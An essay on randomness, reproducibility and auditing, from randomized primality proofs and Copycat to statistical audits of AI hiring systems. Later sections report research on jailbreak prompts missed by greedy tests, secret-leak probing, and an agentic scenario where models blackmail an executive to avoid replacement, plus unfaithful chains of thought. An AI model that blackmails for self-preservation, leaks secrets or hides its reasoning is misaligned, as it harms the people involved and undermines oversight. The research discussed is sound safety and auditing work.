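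Easwaran thinks transferability describes what mathematicians accept, but he leaves open whether they should insist on it. The author who drew the numbers can justifiably be confident in the result. The lack of transferability matters only when other people have to rely on the result, or when a later generation with stricter standards wants to check it.

### Jackson's answer

In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, the computer scientist Jeffrey Jackson (2009) thinks that letting readers make their own draws is a perfectly good solution. He points out that readers of ordinary proofs don't all follow the same steps either. If a proof relies on 3/10 being less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and compare 39 with 40, while another converts both fractions to decimals. Requiring the same steps would rule out many proofs that mathematicians accept.

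Easwaran could drop that requirement and ask only that readers become convinced by thinking about what the author wrote. Jackson replies that this assumes what Easwaran needs to show. The dispute is about whether random trials are an acceptable way to learn mathematics, and a definition under which readers may not use them presupposes that they are not.

Jackson also separates the mathematical claim from the account of how the author reached it. Suppose a paper states that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and adds that the author ran 100 rounds with certain random numbers. The statement about the rounds is a historical claim, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma another way. It can't be proved mathematically and doesn't need to be, because doubtful readers can run as many rounds as they like with numbers they trust.

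Jackson is right that readers don't have to trust the author to believe that n is prime. A reader who tests the supposed prime 91 has about an 82% chance of showing in the first round that it is composite, and will almost certainly do so within five. But Easwaran is right that the author's own run can't convince a suspicious reader. Jackson more or less agrees, since he thinks the author could leave out the list of numbers.

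Easwaran and Jackson want different audits. Easwaran wants the record of one run to be convincing by itself. That would take a draw audit, which checks that the author drew those numbers at random. Jackson wants to know whether the conclusion holds up when other people draw from the same range. That is closer to a distribution audit, and it could succeed even if the author had cheated. An author who used 100 copies of the number 3 instead of drawing at random might still have named a prime. Fresh draws would then support the claim, and few readers would care about the original ones.

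### Algorithms that can survive bad randomness

Jackson's readers need a source of random numbers they trust. Someone might instead have a few trustworthy random bits and a long string of doubtful ones. Girish, Raz and Zhan, in *Is Untrusted Randomness Helpful?*, define a kind of algorithm for this situation. It reads a short string that is certainly random and a longer one that an enemy may have written after seeing the input. It has to meet two conditions:

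- If the long string is in fact random, the algorithm gives the correct answer with a probability of at least 3/4.
- Whatever the long string contains, the algorithm gives either the correct answer or "do not know" with a probability of at least 3/4.

Running the algorithm several times and taking the majority answer can bring both probabilities closer to 1. An enemy who controls the long string can then stop the algorithm from answering, but has little chance of making it give a wrong answer.

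Miller–Rabin by itself doesn't meet this standard. An adversary can make it report that 91 is prime by supplying the numbers 9, 10 and 12. A result of "composite" is safe, because no choice of numbers can produce it for a prime. Replacing "prime" with "do not know" would remove the errors, but the test could then never confirm that a number is prime.

Other methods, such as elliptic curve primality proving, use random draws to search for a certificate, a set of numbers that lets anyone verify that n is prime without further draws. A program could run such a search alongside Miller–Rabin. It would answer "composite" if n failed a round, "prime" if it found a certificate, and "do not know" if it ran out of time. A hostile string could use up the program's time but couldn't make it give a wrong answer, so the program wouldn't need trusted bits. Computer scientists call this a zero-error algorithm.

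Girish and colleagues found that fast algorithms with a very short trusted string, one whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, can solve exactly the same problems as fast zero-error algorithms. One direction of this is easy to show. There are so few possible short strings that a program can try them all. For any given long string, at most a quarter of the short ones lead to a wrong answer, so an answer that more than a quarter of them lead to must be right. If there is no such answer, the program can output "do not know".

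A short trusted string lets programs with very little memory solve every problem they could solve with any number of trusted bits.

Girish and colleagues also describe these algorithms as a kind of proof of randomness. One party sends a long string and tries to convince the other that it is random enough for a particular calculation on a particular input. The receiver learns that the string is unlikely to have caused a wrong answer, which is usually enough for mathematics, but not whether the sender actually tossed coins.

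### Results that can do without their history

For some results, nobody has to ask about the draws. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, computed from the map's derivatives, shows whether the map can be reversed near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the whole map can be reversed.

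On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables, which he had found with the company's language model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote it out the next day on his blog, in What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z as the variables, the three outputs are:

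(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that the map can be reversed. But the map cannot be reversed, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can confirm this by hand. For example, the last output for (1, −3/2, 13/2) is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

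Tao calls the verification extremely quick, but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients vanish, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

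If Alpöge had run Fable with a thousand seeds and thrown away 999 of the answers, the map would still be a valid counterexample. Trying many seeds and keeping the best result is a sensible way to search for one, though it would make a Miller–Rabin result unreliable. The discarded runs would matter only to someone who wanted to know how often Fable solves such problems.

People can also check a result that is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, and of a generalized version of it. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, another proof-checking program. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independently written checker accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.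 Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem in the files matched the standard definition, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would be no use. Rubinstein repeated the main checks on other machines and published scripts so that others can repeat them too (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

All this happened before anyone understood the argument. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Al Jazeera in an interview that Grenada Chronicle's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reprinted. People could rely on the theorem without knowing what random draws Claude had made along the way or why the theorem holds.

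The generalized theorem also provides the fixed list that Easwaran couldn't find. If n is composite, some number no greater than 2(ln n)² will show this, so a tester can try every number up to that limit without random draws. Nobody can choose a composite n that passes every test. For a 300-digit number, however, this takes about 950,000 rounds instead of 20, so most people will probably keep using random draws.

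### Decisions with nothing to check against

The applicant can't verify a rejection in any of these ways. Whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on which numbers anyone draws, and a single failed round proves it composite, however many rounds it has passed. In screening, the draw helped produce the rejection, so a new run that recommends an interview doesn't show that the first was a mistake.

Suppose the applicant follows Jackson's advice and reruns the system once with a new seed. With a 0.4 chance of rejection, two honest runs agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so a different result is hardly evidence of cheating. More runs would only give a better estimate of how often the system rejects the applicant. Jackson can dismiss the author's draws as history because the theorem doesn't depend on them, but the applicant is complaining about a past draw and needs to know whether the company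 really drew B.

Many decisions can be partly checked. If a shop promises refunds within 30 days, the receipt shows whether a customer is entitled to one, however the shop's language model reached its answer. The shop may also give refunds as a gesture of goodwill, and no document can show that a particular customer should have received one of those. An auditor can check the dates directly and ask about draws only where the decision was left to the model's discretion.

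The company could also borrow the "do not know" option. Its system could run all three comparisons, recommend a decision only when they agree, and otherwise pass the application to a person. This applicant's file would have gone to a person, and nobody could have changed that by tampering with the choice of employee. Agreement wouldn't prove that a recommendation was right, since all three comparisons might be poor. But the company would no longer have to ask anyone to trust the choice of employee. If it keeps the draw, it needs a way to prove that it drew honestly, such as committing cryptographically to the seed before it sees the application.

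## Analogies chosen at random: Copycat and Metacat

Nobody can easily judge whether employee B was a good comparison for the applicant, because people and jobs differ in too many ways. Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell began developing in 1983, also finds comparisons partly by chance, but its puzzles are small enough for a reader to judge the result. Its makers ran it hundreds of times on the same puzzle and published how the answers varied.

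In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change ijk in the same way. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) report that almost everyone answers ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. This rule fails for xyz, because no letter follows z and Copycat's alphabet doesn't start again at a. One possible answer is xyd, which treats the rule as "replace the last letter with d". A subtler answer is wyz. Since abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz stops at the end, each can be read as the mirror image of the other. The mirrored rule is to replace the first letter with the previous one in the alphabet, so x changes to w.

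### Small programs drawn from a pool

Small pieces of code called codelets do all of Copycat's work. One codelet might check whether two neighbouring letters are the same, another might estimate how well a proposed link fits with the existing ones, and a third might build the link. Codelets are held in a pool, and each has a number called its urgency. At every step the program draws one codelet at random, with more urgent ones more likely to be drawn, then runs it and removes it from the pool. A codelet can add others to the pool to follow up what it finds.

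Together they interpret the puzzle by linking letters, grouping them, and matching parts of one string to parts of another. When two of the resulting structures are incompatible, a weighted draw decides which one is kept, and the weaker one sometimes wins.

The program also has a network of about 60 concepts, such as "successor", "rightmost" and "opposite". When a codelet builds a successor link, the concept "successor" becomes more active, and active concepts add codelets that search for more examples. The distances between concepts change too. If "opposite" becomes active, "left" moves closer to "right" and "successor" moves closer to "predecessor", which makes it easier for the program to substitute one concept in each pair for the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell call such a substitution a slippage, and the program has to make several to reach the answer wyz.

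Hofstadter and Mitchell agree that for large decisions, such as the next note of a melody, choosing the better action is wiser than choosing at random, but they don't think this holds for the tiny steps that explore what the options are. If the program always ran the most urgent codelet, the others might never run. Suppose 30 codelets with an urgency of 1 explore one idea, and a single codelet with an urgency of 10 explores another. A draw weighted by urgency gives the first idea a 75% chance of the next turn, whereas a strict ranking would make all 30 wait.

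This is a good argument for sharing out turns in proportion to urgency, but a weaker one for doing so by chance, since a fixed rota that gave codelets credit for waiting could produce roughly the same shares. Hofstadter and Mitchell's view that only probabilities can keep the shares fair while the urgencies keep changing seems too strong. A random draw is certainly simpler, though, and Icard's defence of random rules that save computation fits it well.

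### A temperature that the program sets for itself

Like a language model, Copycat has a temperature. Raising it evens out the odds between options, and lowering it favours the stronger ones.

A user or provider normally sets a language model's temperature in advance, and it stays the same however well the text is going. Copycat instead calculates its temperature from the state of its interpretation. The temperature starts at 100, before the program has built anything, and falls as codelets build strong structures that fit together. It rises again if those structures break. The program therefore explores widely while its interpretation is poor and explores less as the interpretation improves.

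Long after they had built this in, Hofstadter and Mitchell realised that the final temperature could serve as a rough rating of the answer, with a lower temperature meaning a better answer. A language model's temperature can't be used this way, because if the screening company sets it to 0.7, it will be 0.7 for both careful and foolish recommendations.

### A run that got stuck

*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1989) describes one run on the xyz puzzle. Codelets first link neighbouring letters and match the c in abc with the z in xyz, because both are rightmost. The temperature drops to 76 and then to 71. The program groups abc as a rising sequence, forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and groups xyz the same way. Everything now matches, and the temperature is almost zero.

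Then the program tries to apply the rule and fails, because z has no successor. The temperature jumps back to 100, so structures that had seemed secure can break up. Because z caused the failure, the concept Z becomes highly active, and the activity spreads to "last in the alphabet" and from there to "first in the alphabet". A codelet proposes matching a with z, which requires two slippages, from leftmost to rightmost and from first to last. On most runs the program either never makes this match or soon destroys it, but on this run the match survives. The program starts to read xyz from right to left as a falling sequence, and the temperature drops to 60 and keeps falling. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives the answer wyz.

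The temperature was nearly zero just before the program got stuck, even though its interpretation of the puzzle could not produce an answer. A low temperature shows only that the structures fit together, which can happen even when they don't solve the puzzle.

Chance affected this run from start to finish, but the case for wyz doesn't depend on it. A reader can check the mirror image without knowing which codelets ran, much as they can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without knowing how many attempts came before it. Unlike the counterexample, though, wyz can't be proved correct, so someone who finds the mirror image far-fetched can reasonably prefer xyd.

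### Common answers and good answers

At the time of that paper, Copycat rarely answered wyz. It more often gave xyd, yyz, or xyz itself, which comes from the rule "change every c to d".

*The Right Concept at the Right Time* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1990) reports about 650 runs of Copycat on another puzzle: "abc becomes abd; what does mrrjjj become?" Copycat gave nine different answers. The most common, mrrkkk, came up 291 times.

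| Answer, most common first | What changes | Average final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | the last group moves to the next letter | 42 |
| mrrjjk | only the last letter moves | 52 |
| mrrjjjj | the last group gets longer | 14 |
| mrrjkk | the last two letters move as a pair | 49 |
| nrrjjj | the first letter moves | 40 |
| mrrjjd | the last letter becomes d | 56 |
| mrrjjj | nothing, as there is no c to change | 65 |
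| mrrddd | the last group becomes d's | 54 |
| drrjjj | the first letter becomes d | 56 |

The answer with by far the lowest temperature, mrrjjjj, is only the third most common. It relies on the lengths of the groups, which are one m, two r's and three j's. The lengths 1, 2, 3 form a rising sequence just as a, b, c does, and changing the last length to its successor gives 1, 2, 4. Over many runs, choosing the most common answer would give mrrkkk, while choosing the one with the lowest temperature would give mrrjjjj. People are similarly divided. According to Mitchell and Hofstadter, most answer mrrkkk, but many find mrrjjjj more satisfying once they have seen it.

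Mitchell and Hofstadter conclude that frequency and final temperature are uncorrelated, so that "obviousness and elegance are independent". Their own figures don't quite support this. The five most common answers all have average temperatures of 52 or less, and the four rarest all average 54 or more. Common answers therefore tend to have lower temperatures in this puzzle, though mrrjjjj is a striking exception. It's safer to conclude only that frequency is a poor guide to the best answer.

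Temperature isn't a reliable guide either. Mitchell and Hofstadter call nrrjjj "downright bizarre", yet its average temperature of 40 is slightly better than the 42 for mrrkkk. Temperature also reflects the designers' taste, because they decided in advance which concepts count as deep and made structures built from those concepts stronger.

In some puzzles the more common answer is also the better one. fargonauts' *Copycat*, a Python version of the program, comes with sample results for ten runs in which abc becomes abd and the program has to change ppqqrr in the same way. It answered ppqqss six times, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and ppqqrs four times, with an average of 37.3. Ten runs are too few to establish which answer is more common, because two equally likely answers would split at least as unevenly as six to four about three-quarters of the time.

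The best answer to the mrrjjj puzzle is uncommon because it depends on an unlikely step. The program easily groups the two r's and the three j's, but to complete the sequence it must also treat the single m as a group, which its design discourages. In the run that Mitchell and Hofstadter describe, it eventually does so because the other groups already exist and the m doesn't fit anywhere else. A group of one is unusual, so its length stands out, and the program then finds the sequence of lengths 1, 2, 3.

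On the way to mrrjjjj, the program at one point chose a weaker rule, "replace the rightmost letter by D", over the better one in a random draw. If it had stopped then, it would have answered mrrddd. It later returned to the better rule. The detour doesn't weaken mrrjjjj as an answer, because the finished interpretation supports it without using the discarded rule.

Chance can also decide between answers that are about equally good. In *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988) show a run in which abc becomes abd and the program has to change ssrrqqpp. It could read the string from left to right as falling through the alphabet and answer ssrrqqoo, or read it from right to left as rising and answer ttrrqqpp. They consider both readings reasonable and equally strong, and write that the program didn't choose the second because of "an unlucky throw of the dice". Such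 a tie permits a random choice, but the good reasons for ssrrqqoo don't explain why the program gave that answer instead of ttrrqqpp. Hofstadter and Mitchell also warn that showing one run per puzzle is somewhat misleading, since other runs take different routes and often reach different answers.

### A program that keeps a record

Copycat can't explain how it reached an answer or why one answer is better than another. James Marshall extended it to do both in Metacat, the subject of his 1999 doctoral dissertation. *Metacat Home Page* (Marshall, 2016) describes a log, the Temporal Trace, that records the main events of a run, such as when the program builds a group that spans a whole string, makes a slippage between two concepts, or creates a new rule. When Metacat finds an answer, it also stores the rule, the correspondences and the general themes behind it.

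A user can select two stored answers, such as mrrkkk and mrrjjjj, and the program will write a short comparison in English. It bases the comparison on the stored structures, so a reader can check the text against them. The program also writes a running commentary on its "thoughts", and the user can switch the commentary's tone between chatty and neutral. Switching rewrites the text already on the screen, even after the run is over. Both versions describe the same events, though the chatty one may give the impression of a livelier mind.

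Hofstadter and Mitchell had doubts about any story of this kind. They compared a Copycat run to a basketball game. After a basket, commentators describe a neat series of passes, although players who never touched the ball also shaped the play by drawing defenders away. Similarly, an observer can divide a finished run into purposeful stages, but Hofstadter and Mitchell gave this as an example of an outsider's interpretation, and other divisions would be just as legitimate.

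Metacat's log avoids part of this problem because the program writes it during the run, but it still leaves out most of what happened. For example, it records that the program built a group, but not all the random draws that let the necessary codelets run before their rivals. Repeating a run exactly requires the seed and the same stored answers, because Metacat won't produce an answer if an identical one is already in its memory.

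The program writes the log during the run, and the log can also change what the program does next. Some codelets search it for signs that the program is repeating itself, then temporarily strengthen particular themes or concepts in response. Marshall provides a switch that turns these codelets off while the logging continues, so a user can test whether the log affected the program's behaviour.

### What the record can justify

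An accurate log could explain drrjjj just as well as mrrjjjj, but drrjjj would still be a poor answer. To justify an answer, someone has to judge whether the rule and correspondences behind it make a good analogy. Metacat helps with this by comparing the support for one answer with the support for another.

Metacat can even look for a justification for an answer it didn't produce. In what Marshall calls answer justification mode, the user types in an answer and the program works backwards to find out why, or whether, it makes sense. In one of his demonstrations, the problem is "abc becomes abd; what does ijk become?" and the answer given is abd. Most people would call this a smart-aleck reply, but Metacat justifies it with a rule that changes the first letter to a, the second to b and the third to d. The rule fits both strings, although it replaces the a and b in abc with the same letters.

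The rule is a possible justification, if not a very attractive one, but it can't explain where the answer came from, because a person typed it in. It would become a rationalisation if somebody presented it as the reason Metacat had chosen abd. The demonstration also shows how little a consistent set of reasons proves by itself, since a program that searches for reasons can sometimes find them for an answer that hardly anybody would defend. (Whether a language model's own account of its reasoning is any more reliable is a separate matter, since nothing guarantees that the model writes it from a log.)

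A log like Metacat's would help the rejected applicant mainly by allowing a comparison. The company could show the similarities that linked the applicant to employee B alongside the applicant's similarities to employee A. If A was the closer match by the company's own standards, the applicant would have good grounds to contest the rejection, even if the log perfectly described how the system reached B.

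## Auditing the distribution

A log of one run can show how the company's system arrived at employee B, but not how often it would do so again. An auditor needs a distribution audit to find that out.

The main argument for auditing the probabilities is that the company controls them. It chose the model, the instructions and the temperature, and these choices set the odds for everyone who applies. Unless someone tampered with the draw, the company had no further influence on whether the number came out as 0.72 or 0.27. An auditor who can run the system can also estimate the odds without seeing any logs or seeds. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that reproducibility allows two runs to produce different texts, as long as the rates of success and failure stay the same from one batch of runs to the next. They think stable rates matter more than identical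 text for many safety questions, though they still want exact replay for forensic work.

A single run can mislead an auditor. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had several models score the same 572 CVs seven times each, with identical instructions, and averaged the scores to find the top five candidates in each pool. On average, a single run left 18% of these candidates out of GPT-6.1 Sol's top five and 30% out of GPT-6 Luna's, partly because of ties at the cut-off.

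This noise can look like bias. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a line to the CVs stating that the candidate was Asian, half of Luna's original top five dropped out, compared with 39% when the line stated that the candidate was White. But none of Luna's differences in average score between groups was statistically significant, and many candidates also dropped out in a rerun with unchanged CVs. Noise can also hide bias. JEV, a small model that outputs probabilities instead of text, gave almost the same scores every time, so effects of less than half a point on a 100-point scale were visible. Luna's scores varied about eight times as much, which was enough to hide effects of that size.

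*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), an audit of how models settle consumer complaints, uses "arbitrariness" for differences that come from wording, the order of the options or sampling noise. It uses "profiling" only for differences that depend on who seems to be complaining. In one model's output, the complainant's apparent identity accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation among rewritten versions of the same complaint. The two faults need different remedies, and an auditor who runs each case once can't tell which one they have found.

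### How many runs it takes

Suppose the true chance of an interview is 60%. In n independent runs, the share of interviews will typically differ from 60% by about √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), the standard error. For 100 runs this is 4.9 percentage points, and about 95% of audits will find a share within twice that distance of 60%. An auditor who sees 60 interviews in 100 runs can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many runs.

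Comparing two groups takes far more. Suppose the auditor changes the name on the application and the true rate falls from 60% to 55%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of runs needed for each name is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the difference to be detected. With only 100 runs for each name, the auditor would detect that difference about 11% of the time, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence that the name didn't matter.

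Rare failures require a different calculation. If a system fails with probability q on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. So after 300 runs without a failure, an auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the company processes 50,000 applications a year, a 1% failure rate would affect 500 people.

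| What the auditor wants to establish | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| A rate near 60%, to within 10 points | about 100 |
| A rate near 60%, to within 3 points | about 1,000 |
| A rate near 60%, to within 1 point | about 9,200 |
| That rates of 60% and 55% differ | about 1,500 for each group |
| That rates of 60% and 59% differ | about 38,000 for each group |
| That a failure rate is below 1% | about 300, all without a failure |

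These figures assume that the runs are independent. Fresh seeds normally ensure this, unless the provider reuses earlier answers. More runs also can't make up for too few applications. Three thousand runs on one résumé under two names would measure the name's effect on that résumé quite well, but the effect might differ or even reverse on another résumé.

An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. With 36 independent comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, guarded against this by fixing their main test in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant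 after the correction.

Vohra and Ravikiran were following up a benchmark on charitable aid, in which the same models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They didn't find this reversal in the new settings, although their data on ranking in lending and triage were too imprecise to exclude a penalty as large as the published one. They conclude that the design of an audit affects its result more than demographic bias does. The screening company's auditor should therefore test the system the way the company uses it. If the company ranks applicants against each other, rating them separately could give the wrong answer however many runs the auditor does.

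### What the likeliest output leaves out

A single run with greedy decoding, which takes the top-scoring token at every step, can miss outcomes that repeated runs would reveal. In the screening case, an auditor who ran the system this way once per application and treated the result as typical would find no rejections, although 40% of the company's own runs end in one.

Greedy decoding doesn't reliably find the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, while it starts with "No" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces an answer with a probability of 6%, even though the "No" answer has a probability of 40%.

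Joshi and colleagues are mainly worried about safety tests, many of which use only greedy decoding. A greedy test measures a risk of zero if the greedy answer is harmless, even if the model sometimes gives harmful answers when sampled. If it gives them with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For a q of 1% and 16 attempts, which anyone with a "regenerate" button can make, this is about 15%.

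In one of their cases, the greedy answer to a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training was harmless, but 3 of 16 sampled answers were harmful. They estimate q at 0.19, which would make at least one harmful answer in 16 attempts about 97% likely. Sixteen answers are too few to support that precision. The 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 4% to 46%, and at 4% the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 attempts would be about 48%, which is well below 97% but still substantial.

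Joshi and colleagues chose this prompt as an illustration and don't present it as representative. They also describe the values in some of their model comparison tables as simulated, so those tables can't show how often greedy tests miss harmful answers in practice. The formula is enough to show that greedy tests can miss them. Their suggestion that 32 samples give a sharply concentrated estimate is too optimistic, because for a q of 0.19 the margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points either way.

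Greedy testing can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may get a maths problem wrong on its greedy path but right on most others. A greedy audit is appropriate only for a system that uses greedy decoding when it makes real decisions.

A model like JEV outputs a probability for each option, so the auditor can read the odds directly instead of sampling. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* points out that the probabilities may reveal differences that final decisions hide. If a system always takes the most likely option, two customers with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 for a refund will both get one, and only the probabilities show that the second customer came close to a refusal.

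### One leak and many clean runs

Suppose the company promises that its system will never reveal one applicant's details to another. A single run that does so disproves the promise. To support the promise, an auditor would have to consider every possible input and every possible draw.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, make this difference precise. They describe a run by its prompt and the string of random bits that determined the draws. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the bits can repeat a leaking run and quickly confirm the leak. Deciding whether any leaking run exists is NP-complete, which means that such a run is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be extremely hard to find. Proving that no leaking run exists is hard in another way, because there is probably no general method for producing a short, easily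 checked proof.

Allowing a small rate of leaks makes certification harder still. If the company promises a leak rate below 1% for every prompt, a single leak no longer disproves the promise. The auditor has to work out, for every prompt, what fraction of the random bit strings lead to a leak. This is easier if the program's only random step is a final draw from a table it computes, because the auditor can add up the probabilities of the leaking outputs. A chain of thought doesn't allow this, because each draw affects the probabilities for the next.

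Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited search misses. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they combined eight roles, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure into 4,096 prompts, and ran all of them with greedy decoding. The secret leaked on at least one prompt in 30 of the 48 combinations of secret and trained model.

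An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would have found no leak in about 41% of those 30 leaking cases. Most of the misses came from cases with seven or fewer leaking prompts. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor has to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. If an auditor tries 256 prompts and finds no leak, the 95% confidence limit is 46 leaking prompts among the 4,096, close to the 48 given by the 3/n rule.

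These experiments used greedy decoding, so the missed leaks came from untried prompts, not random sampling, but the same calculation applies to seeds. If one seed in 4,096 makes the screening system reject someone for their birthplace, 256 runs with different seeds will miss it about 94% of the time.

Even a complete search covers only the conditions it was run under. Feng and Stiller ran all the prompts once in groups of eight and once alone. In one case, the only prompt that leaked in the grouped runs didn't leak when run alone, so the verdict changed from unsafe to safe. When they repeated the single runs in the same order, every output was the same.

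A company that wants a guarantee may do better by changing the system than by testing it longer. Feng and Stiller mention a trusted filter that replaces any leaking answer with a safe one. The auditor would then have to check the filter, which could be a far simpler program than the model.

### Finding where the odds change

The overall rate doesn't show which part of the reasoning produced it. To find that part, Macar and colleagues cut off a finished chain of thought just before each sentence in turn, let the model continue from there many times, and record the outcomes. Bigelow and colleagues did roughly the same with single tokens.

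In the screening case, the chance of an interview is 60% until the model names an employee. Once it has written "Compare this applicant with B", the chance is zero. The model might then write three careful paragraphs about B's poor record and the applicant's similar background. Somebody who read only this chain would probably take those paragraphs as the reason for the rejection, but resampling would show that the outcome was settled before the model wrote them.

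Macar and colleagues applied the method to a test scenario from earlier research. A model that handles a company's email reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model and replace it with another system. Some models then threaten to expose the affair. The researchers collected 20 chains from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

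They measure a sentence's importance by comparing two sets of outcomes: those that follow when the sentence is present, and those that follow when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability of an outcome without the sentence, q is its probability with the sentence, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the chance of blackmail is 60% with a sentence and 30% without it, and there are only two outcomes, the result is about 0.18.

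This measure can understate a sentence's importance, because the model may restate the same idea soon after the sentence is removed. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling whenever the idea returns, and call the number of attempts needed to eliminate it the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four attempts. Their importance was also tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, for example to email the executive about the affair, mattered more. The simpler measure did not show this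 difference because it gave similar values for every kind of sentence.

Macar and colleagues suggest that when a model declares that its survival comes first and then blackmails someone, the declaration works more like a rationalisation than a motive. A reader with only one chain would naturally have taken it as the motive. They call this a null finding because they measured the effects of written sentences, not what happened inside the models. Every continuation also followed a prompt that described the coming shutdown, so a model could have acted to preserve itself without writing that down. Removing the threat from the prompt would test the motive more directly.

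The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on whether a person or the model wrote it. Earlier researchers had edited chains of thought by hand. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they had the model generate sentences with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail or whistleblowing stopped completely. The handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or quickly wrote over them. An auditor who edits a chain by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no influence on the decision.

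Resampling can also reveal an influence that the chain never mentions. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual because the hint had slightly changed the odds at many steps, so there was no single false sentence for a reader to find.

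In the résumé experiment with Qwen3-8B, Macar and colleagues applied the same idea with less computation. They generated 500 chains for each version of each résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the rate of interview recommendations after the model writes a sentence from that group. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified lowered the rate, as did some that mentioned skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish.

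These effects differ from simple correlations. Chains that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect on the outcome because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

The résumés were the same for every candidate except for the name and email address, and the chains almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. Even so, the model used some kinds of sentence more often for Black women than for White men, and these differences correlated weakly (0.25) with the sentences' effects on the decision. In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between the two groups' interview rates, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. That analysis also didn't use resampling, so it is weaker evidence about causes. No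 single chain could have revealed this pattern, because each sentence looks like an ordinary remark about a candidate.

The method takes a lot of computation. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence in a 100-sentence chain would mean generating 10,000 texts. Even then, comparing two sets of 100 continuations has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so averages over many similar sentences are more trustworthy than the figure for any one of them.

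### Is it the same model?

A thousand test runs are useful only if they come from the system that makes the real decisions. Many companies use models through an API, a service that takes a prompt and returns text, and they can't see which model is running. A provider can save money by using a compressed version of the advertised model or sending some requests to a cheaper one.

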